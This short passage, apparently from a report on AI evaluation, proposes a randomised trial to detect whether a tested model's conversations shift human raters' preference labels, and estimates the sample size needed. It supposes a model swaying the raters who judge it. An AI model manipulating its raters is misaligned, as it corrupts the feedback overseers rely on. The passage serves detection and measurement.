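A developer could also measure a shared shift directly, using the design of the persuasion experiments. It would randomly assign raters to talk to either the model being tested or a neutral one, then have both groups label the same pairs of responses. Any systematic difference between the groups' labels would come from the conversations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 9,800 independent labels per group. A smaller trial could easily miss an effect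 that would decide a close vote among 10,000 raters.
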